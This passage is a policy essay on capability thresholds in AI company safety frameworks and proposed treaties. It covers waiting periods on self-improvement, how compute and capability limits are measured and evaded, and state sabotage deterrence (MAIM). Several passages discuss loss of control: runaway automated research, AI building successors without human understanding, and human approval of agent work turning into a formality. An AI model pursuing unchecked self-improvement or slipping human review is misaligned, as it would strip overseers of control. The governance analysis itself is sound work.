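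The threshold crossings of 2025 and early 2026 led to more safeguards but no pause. Anthropic's ASL-3 is the best-documented case. The company was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it acted as if they had. It built filters to block dangerous requests and tightened security, at what it considered a reasonable cost. In the month the standard took effect, Anthropic also narrowed its security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users, not from stolen models.

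Anthropic gave several reasons for withdrawing its pause pledge. Tests had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could neither show that they were dangerous nor rule it out, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had also become less interested in regulation, and some of the security that the higher levels required was beyond any one company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also said it made little sense to promise a pause alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had withdrawn the pledge before having to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals, but it expected that it might face that choice.

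Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would halt development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The models in the table reached only High, so nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would follow that rule.

### The threshold for automated research

The automation of AI research may be the most important rung on these ladders, because an AI that speeds up its own development brings all the later rungs closer. In 2025 Anthropic had a lower level for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has only one threshold, which the company reaches if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at double the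 usual pace, probably because of automated research.

Doubling the pace means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brought the equivalent of nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would bring 81 times as much.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It excluded this case because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. If a state had reinterpreted a treaty limit like this while approaching it, its rival would have suspected salami tactics.

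Despite the new definition, Anthropic soon declared the threshold met, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

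On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay a voluntary precaution and not a response to any incident.

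This crossing came closer than any of the others to causing a pause, but the evidence for a connection is mostly the timing. The policy did not require a delay. At this threshold, it guarantees an outside review of the company's risk report if the public version leaves out a lot. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. The company's other research continued during the delay, which limited its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

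The announcement is a problem for the MIRI draft, which relies on stopping before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. It also came less than two years after Clymer and colleagues warned that most of their safeguards would take more than two years to prepare.

### A company's rule and a pact between states

A company that sets its own limits also decides whether it has reached them. It can change them without a rival's consent, which a state would need to change a treaty. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its mission.

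A company that commits to limits on its AI gets no restraint from its competitors in return, so it has no cooperation to lose by breaking the commitment. OpenAI was already racing, so it would not have raced harder if Anthropic had failed to pause. A company does risk its reputation, the loyalty of its staff and sometimes a fine. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks, but they may revise those frameworks if they explain why. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, which leaves it freer to change its voluntary policy.

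Anthropic gave up its pause pledge partly because it was one-sided. A pact would remove that objection, so the end of the pledge is little evidence against a pact. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about states, estimating that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up.

Anthropic's current policy takes a step towards reciprocity. The company promises to delay its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its models are safe. If there is strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Otherwise it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing, even in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to continue is greatest. OpenAI's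 and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also allowed them to take account of competitors with weaker safeguards.

If every company waits for evidence that the others are careful, someone has to supply that evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even before the removals, much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A foreign government would probably get less access than an evaluator the company had invited, and would trust a summary less.

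The companies' record on safeguards may also make AI rungs look stronger than they are. Companies adopted safeguards they could afford while continuing to sell their models. A treaty limit that blocked the next model would cost them far more.

### A compulsory wait

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines American legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. The legislation would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

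The speed limit would require a company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding. But companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently, and there is no obvious point at which such help becomes dangerous. A sixty-day waiting period avoids having to find one. The company may use AI for any kind of research, as long as people have had some time to examine the model first. Sixty days is arbitrary, as was the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but it gives both sides a clear limit.

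The proposal adds a third kind of rung to the existing ones.

| Scheme | Whom it binds | What a rung means |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | States that join | Condition above 10²² operations, stop above 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre's tiers | Developers, through national law and later treaties | Conditions, with a stop at the top tier |
| Clymer and colleagues' thresholds | Nobody | Conditions to meet in advance |
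| EU AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers above a compute threshold | Conditions |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Anthropic | Conditions, with a stop if it could not meet them |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Anthropic | Conditions, with a delay in two situations |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | OpenAI | Condition at High, stop at Critical |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier developers in the United States | Wait of 60 to 90 days, plus conditions |
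| Anthropic's experiment | Anthropic | Wait of 14 days |

At the end of November, Anthropic began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei argued that even this wait prevents the company from immediately using a new model to develop the next one, and he may lengthen it.

Most critics think both waits are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested them in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

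The delay is modest because research continues with the previous model. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last, then during a 60-day wait the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations of models, it would lose 120 days. The wait slows research more if generations arrive less than 60 days apart, because the model doing the research then falls two or more generations behind the newest one.

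Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gets similar results. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. He also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by making a series of upgrades that are each too small to count as significant.

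He nonetheless supports the idea and would like a longer wait. He values the 14-day version partly as practice. But he would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, because he expects endless disputes about whether the safeguards are adequate.

Others object to the aim as well as the 14-day wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than a federal one.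 But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees limited value in getting other companies to match them.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and developers can build it safely, and because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement can gain enough time. Even the waiting period, a delay of three and a half to five months, would use up most of the American lead if Chinese developers did not adopt it and the lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

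## How AI rungs are measured and how soon they are passed

Amodei's waiting period depends on someone measuring how much more capable a new model is. Rivals could avoid measuring capability by counting the operations used in training, or by watching for a particular act, such as letting AI run research without human approval.

| Rung marked by | What an outsider can observe | How a developer could get round it | How it ages |
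|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large groups of chips, but not what they are doing | Train on scattered chips, copy a stronger model, or spend more computation after training | The same number of operations produces a stronger model each year |
| Tested capability | Scores of models that the developer releases or hands over | Withhold the best model, or have it tested with poor tools | Models outgrow the tests |
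| A discrete act | Very little without access to the company | Approve everything without checking | The wording lasts, but approval can become a formality |

### Training compute

Large training runs are hard to hide. According to *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. An outsider can find the buildings but needs monitoring equipment to tell what the chips are doing. If rivals distrusted the equipment, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that they were off, but they would lose the benefits of running existing models.

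A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Tadepalli (2026) mentions two of the easier gains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers removed duplicated text from web training data and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Estimates of the overall reduction in computation vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60. The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

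| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 40 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Factor of 3 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Factor of 6 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Factor of 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

If the ban in MIRI's draft treaty stayed at 10²⁴ operations while the number needed to train a model of a given strength fell by a factor of 3 each year, after two years the ban would allow models as strong as those that now take 9 × 10²⁴. At a factor of 60 each year, it would allow models as strong as those that now take 3.6 × 10²⁷, which is above even Aguirre's cap. To keep banning the same models, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller groups of chips. The 16 chips that the draft lets people keep unmonitored could perform 1.1 × 10²³ operations in about eleven weeks.

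A ban might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from the growth of training runs rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need computation to test ideas. But a cap on each training run would still let them do many small experiments. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft to hold AI back for more than a few months.

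Developers can also use computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If a small model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten and can recognise a correct answer, 22 independent tries give it a 90% chance of success. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold match one trained above it. For now, many of these methods stop helping at some point. If someone gave a model like GPT-4 (2023) 100,000 times its usual computation, most of it might help little.

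Other shortcuts start from a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that further training for a particular purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Both methods may keep a capable model under the threshold if a law counts only the operations in the latest training run.

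*Beyond Training* (2026) reports a common view among researchers that compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own to regulate AI. Inspectors can use the thresholds to decide which models to test.

### Tested capability

Finding out whether a model has passed a capability threshold requires testing it, and outsiders can test only the models they can access. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first look for the software tools that bring out the model's abilities. They then run the model six times on each task and check that it didn't cheat and had enough computation to finish. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

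A developer that wanted a low score could give its model poor tools or too little computation, since the test setup can greatly affect the result. According to ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November 2026 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's data on its agents' performance in its own research. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated on METR's scale were 33 times those in OpenAI's data. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real research is messier. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, a factor of 33 equals 18 months of progress. Two governments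 that agreed to stop at "one-day tasks" could therefore disagree by more than a year about when AI had reached that point.

Developers can also respond to a limit on one model by using another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computation given to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59% the following week. Other models made up about 85% of that drop. The restriction was meant to improve security, but developers could also switch models in response to a limit meant to slow research.

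### A discrete act

The rule "No AI research without human approval" marks a difference in kind, as Schelling wanted, because a person either approved the work or did not. Better algorithms don't change what the rule means. But satellite images can't show whether someone approved the work, so outsiders would need company records, interviews with staff or an on-site inspector to check compliance.

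A company could also keep the rule in form only. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release systems. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. By October, the average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent the whole working day only checking would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. If the number of agents keeps growing, people may end up approving work without reviewing it.

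AI is also taking over research gradually. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. In October, they finished 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These changes are meaningful, but a negotiator would struggle to say why rivals should stop at 30% rather than 35%. Part of the rise may come from staff getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

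Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which it estimated at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A limit of "a quarter of research" would therefore mean different amounts of automation at the two companies unless negotiators chose one definition.

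### How long a rung lasts

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If each rung is set at a time horizon *k* times as long as the one below, AI takes 3.6 × log₂ *k* months to go from one to the next at that rate. The last column uses the longer doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Factor between rungs | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
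|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 100 | 24 | 47 |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. On the faster trend, they would reach 108 hours around June 2027 and 270 hours around November 2027.

Diplomacy is usually slower. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported, and they allowed two more years for the drafting. If the trend continued, AI would pass 13 rungs spaced a factor of 10 apart in that time. Autonomous weapons may be an unusually slow case, since the United States and Russia both resisted binding rules. But time horizons could grow a hundredfold even in the two years it took to negotiate Iran's enrichment cap. Rivals who want several AI thresholds will probably have to agree on all of them at once, because they won't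 have time to negotiate each one as they approach it.

Rivals may spend little time on the same rung. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate. If a rung lasts seven months and one rival is four months behind the other, both are on it for only three months.

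AI also advances in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the measured time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. If there had been rungs at 7 and 10 hours, this one release would have passed both.

Test scores can jump further. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every puzzle. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached the 70.3% mentioned above, so models would have passed rungs at 10%, 30% and 50% in that time.

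Ho and colleagues' formula helps explain such jumps. It models a score as σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If *α* is 10, a model 0.46 units below the test's difficulty scores 1%, and one 0.09 units above it scores 71%. That 0.55-unit gap is only a year of ordinary progress on their trend. A steep rise in score can therefore reflect a much steadier rise in capability, and rungs set at equal score intervals would not mark equal increases in danger.

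### Making rungs last longer

The simplest remedy is to space rungs widely. With a factor of 100 between them, each would last about two years at the current rate, and there would be fewer lines to remember. But governments would have to define the next line before anyone had seen a system that strong. Starting from 27 hours, the next line would be at 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. With lines so far apart, AI could also become much more dangerous without crossing one.

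Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between length and difficulty was more regular above 30 minutes, so this problem matters less for rungs at today's levels.

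Automatic adjustment suits compute thresholds. A treaty could divide its limit by three each year, from 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²³ and then 1.1 × 10²³. Both sides could calculate the limit years in advance, but it would no longer be a fixed round number that everyone remembers. Developers might also rush to finish large training runs before each cut, as the superpowers rushed to test large bombs before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests that monitoring must either expand or cover a large amount of computing power from the start.

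Three might be the wrong number, so the parties may want to revise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says regulators should be able to change thresholds quickly, and notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Rival states have no common authority that could do this for them, and each would suspect the other of proposing whichever number suited its own next model.

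A safety margin puts the agreed line below the level that governments fear. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, shows why the margin may have to be large. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. If the people it timed were unusually fast or slow, the true time horizons could differ from the published ones by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so outsiders know how fast time horizons are growing better than how long they are.

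Suppose two governments fear AI that can do 1,000-hour tasks. They allow a factor of 2.3 for measurement error and, at the current rate of progress, 1.1 for two weeks of testing and 1.8 for the three months needed to agree on a response. The product is about 4.5, so the agreed line should be at about 220 hours. But both governments know that crossing 220 hours is probably not dangerous in itself, which leaves room for salami tactics. The margin also equals about eight months of progress, slightly more than it takes to get from one rung to the next when rungs are a factor of four apart.

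Governments could also set thresholds by forecast, for instance by agreeing to start stricter rules on the date they expect AI to reach a certain level. This would prevent disputes about whether a threshold has been passed. But the rules would no longer depend on what any model can do, and a bad forecast would bring them in too early or too late.

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in ways that affect how long a rung can be expected to last. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that. The 27 hours reported in November is close to the forecast, but METR measured it on newer, harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. A government that had planned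 on the old doubling time of seven months would have expected a rung spanning a tenfold increase in time horizon to last almost two years instead of one.

AI's contribution to its own development makes the next forecast harder still. Tadepalli simulates AI research with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI can do a growing share of research tasks and does more research with each chip, with both changes fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient. Progress never keeps accelerating in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows most slowly, but it does in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grows fastest.

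## What rivals could do when a rung is crossed

If AI progress keeps speeding up, governments will have less time to decide how to respond to a rival that passes an agreed limit. Much of the debate about their options concerns MAIM, the idea that states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

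### The sabotage ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI could destroy everyone if it didn't. They therefore expect rivals to disrupt the project before it succeeds, and the possible responses form a ladder.

| Step | What the target would notice | What the step does politically |
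|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually nothing | Shows how far the rival has got |
| Covert sabotage | A setback it may not be able to explain | Delays the project while both governments can stay silent |
| Overt cyberattack | An attack with a likely culprit | Shows resolve, and forces the target to decide whether to reply |
| Physical attack on AI facilities | An act of war | Risks retaliation in kind |
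| Wider hostilities | Attacks on things unrelated to AI | Punishes the state as well as stopping the project |

Governments might do some of this without any agreed ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer MAIM's critics by arguing that the danger of sabotage comes from the race itself. They want states to make the ladder clear in advance so that a government knows which projects its rivals fear most and can choose less alarming ones. A government that faces a mild response is then more likely to recognise it as a warning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which is mostly critical, adds that an early warning gives the target a chance to back down. The warning also lets the other side find out whether a mild step is enough before trying a harsher one.

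The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack before a rival finishes its AI project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the difference matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike would disarm the enemy with probability π. Success has a value of *V*, failure brings a loss of *D*, and the attempt brings a loss of *I* whether or not it succeeds. If waiting is safe, a strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *D* at 1,000, *I* at 10 and a 10% chance of success, *V* must exceed 9,100.

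Waiting is safe in this calculation because a state that could still retaliate after an attack has little reason to fear one. In an AI race, a state that waits may lose its ability to retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. It also suffers if the leader loses control of its AI. The paper assumes that the winner's dominance would be total. Delaney questions this assumption in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, because even a superintelligent AI might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. If dozens survived, waiting would be less dangerous than that assumption implies.

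### Knowing when to act

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that AI development offers no obvious moment at which to attack. As Mazarr restates their argument, intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

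In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may struggle to track a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is harder to observe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast, and spread across too many laboratories, to follow. Spying is itself provocative, because a spy who monitors a rival's model could also steal it. With poor intelligence, a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If both sides fear a mistaken attack, each has a reason to attack first.

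Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any AI race. They draw a red line at fully automated AI research, and think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, had argued that such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

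Even a period of months helps only if outsiders can tell when it begins. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided could rise from nearly half to nearly all without any event that a foreign government would notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. An ambiguous line may make a cautious government hold back, but it gives two governments no shared point at which each expects the other to stop.

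In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson from the same American policy: ambiguous threats, if they deter at all, can also deter sabotage. If the Chinese government thought a cyberattack on American AI projects could lead to nuclear war, it might not dare to attack.

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney also thinks a gradual climb could reveal unannounced red lines. The mildest sabotage, however, is covert. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the target can't tell who did it. But if engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, their government learns nothing about anyone's red line. A government that wants to send a message has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and so give up much of the safety of acting covertly.

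### Seven conditions for one rung

MIRI lists seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter. The table applies them to fully automated AI research, mostly following MIRI's assessment.

| Condition | Does this rung meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the feared thing without crossing the line | Probably, if this is the only practical route to superintelligence |
| Others can monitor the line | Doubtful without access to the company |
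| They can state it clearly | Partly, because automation rises by degrees |
| They are able to carry out the threat | They could probably delay the project but might not stop it |
| They are willing to carry it out | Doubtful for a physical attack on a nuclear power |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful if the only cost is a delay |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Probably, though fear could make its leaders reckless |

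The sixth point may be the weakest. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would if rivals wrecked the programme. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. The state does better by trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time. MIRI doubts that sabotage would be so reliable, because developers can restart a damaged training run or go back to a version saved before the attack. In the small sample of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

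A government could also threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That threat would be strong enough to matter but much more likely to cause a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less threatening methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would also learn more about its intentions.

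These benefits are plausible, but they would only slow a race, not end it. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The threat works only if all three happen, and multiplying his estimates, which are personal judgements, puts the chance of that at about 25%.

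MIRI would move the line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more and have longer to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also want earlier lines with wider safety margins, once inspections make those lines enforceable. They think the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing that it can't yet detect. On either view, monitoring has to come before a ladder with many small steps. Earlier lines also call for milder responses, since few governments would bomb a data centre for slightly exceeding a size limit.

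The sabotage ladder could also lose its milder steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But companies have good reasons to improve security, such as keeping criminals from stealing a model, and the same measures may also stop a foreign government from using any option between espionage and a missile strike.

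### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr bases his alternative on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. An AI might far surpass people at programming while biology or military strategy remained too complicated to master through intelligence alone. New discoveries would also take years to turn into factories or weapons. If he is right, crossing any one rung would not give a state absolute power over another, and so would not justify a war.

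He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
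- It would protect its infrastructure, disperse and harden its AI facilities, and prepare the public for disruption.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He thinks the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and he wants an AI programme that could survive an attack in the same way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would likewise have the United States protect its AI systems and prepare to counter new AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

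Mazarr recommends the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid. If one government follows Mazarr's advice while its rival still plans for sabotage, the rival may see the new protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. The promise not to attack would have to come before the hardening, or at least at the same time.

Mazarr's premise has mixed implications for a ladder of agreed limits. On the favorable side, if the premise is right, a government gains little by crossing a limit first, so a modest penalty can deter it. A government that discovers a rival's violation late can also recover, so it has time to investigate. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lasted under similar conditions.

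If AI advances in small steps, the lines are harder to see and easier to cross a little at a time. Governments may also be less willing to accept any limits, because no single step looks dangerous enough to give up. Yet a thousand steps that each increased a state's AI capability by half a percent would increase it almost 150-fold in total. Rivals may also struggle to agree on which rungs are equivalent if one leads in programming and the other in robotics.

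A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM by arguing that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, and that a short delay can become a large gap if progress accelerates. A state with a six-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every two months. Mazarr's argument is therefore much stronger for the lower rungs than for a rung at which AI takes over its own development.

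Reassurance might still matter near that rung. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main problems it identifies are that a penalty that looks large today might not restrain a country that AI had made far stronger, and that the country's leaders or their aims might change. Large sacrifices prove little, because an aggressive government would gladly make them too if they kept its rivals from attacking while it was still vulnerable.

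But a rival may not need complete reassurance. It might doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that Washington would abuse its position. If it gives each of these an even chance, it sees a 12.5% chance of disaster. If it would go to war at 10%, reassurance that cut the chance of abuse from 50% to 35% would lower the total to about 9%, and the rival would hold back even though it still distrusted Washington.

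### Responses short of sabotage

Under an agreed ladder, governments could match milder responses to particular findings. The scheme below is only an illustration.

| What a government finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A late or missing notification | Consultation |
| Signs of training above an agreed limit | Inspection |
| A confirmed crossing of a middle rung | Suspension of shared benefits, and perhaps a matching step |
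| Fully automated research, with inspectors shut out | Emergency talks, with any threat of sabotage held back until then |

Consultation takes little effort and can clear up an honest mistake, as when the superpowers agreed in advance to tolerate slight breaches of their nuclear test limit. Patell and Guest warn that private assurances are easy to fake, but they still value regular contact, partly because it can reveal that a rival is considering an attack.

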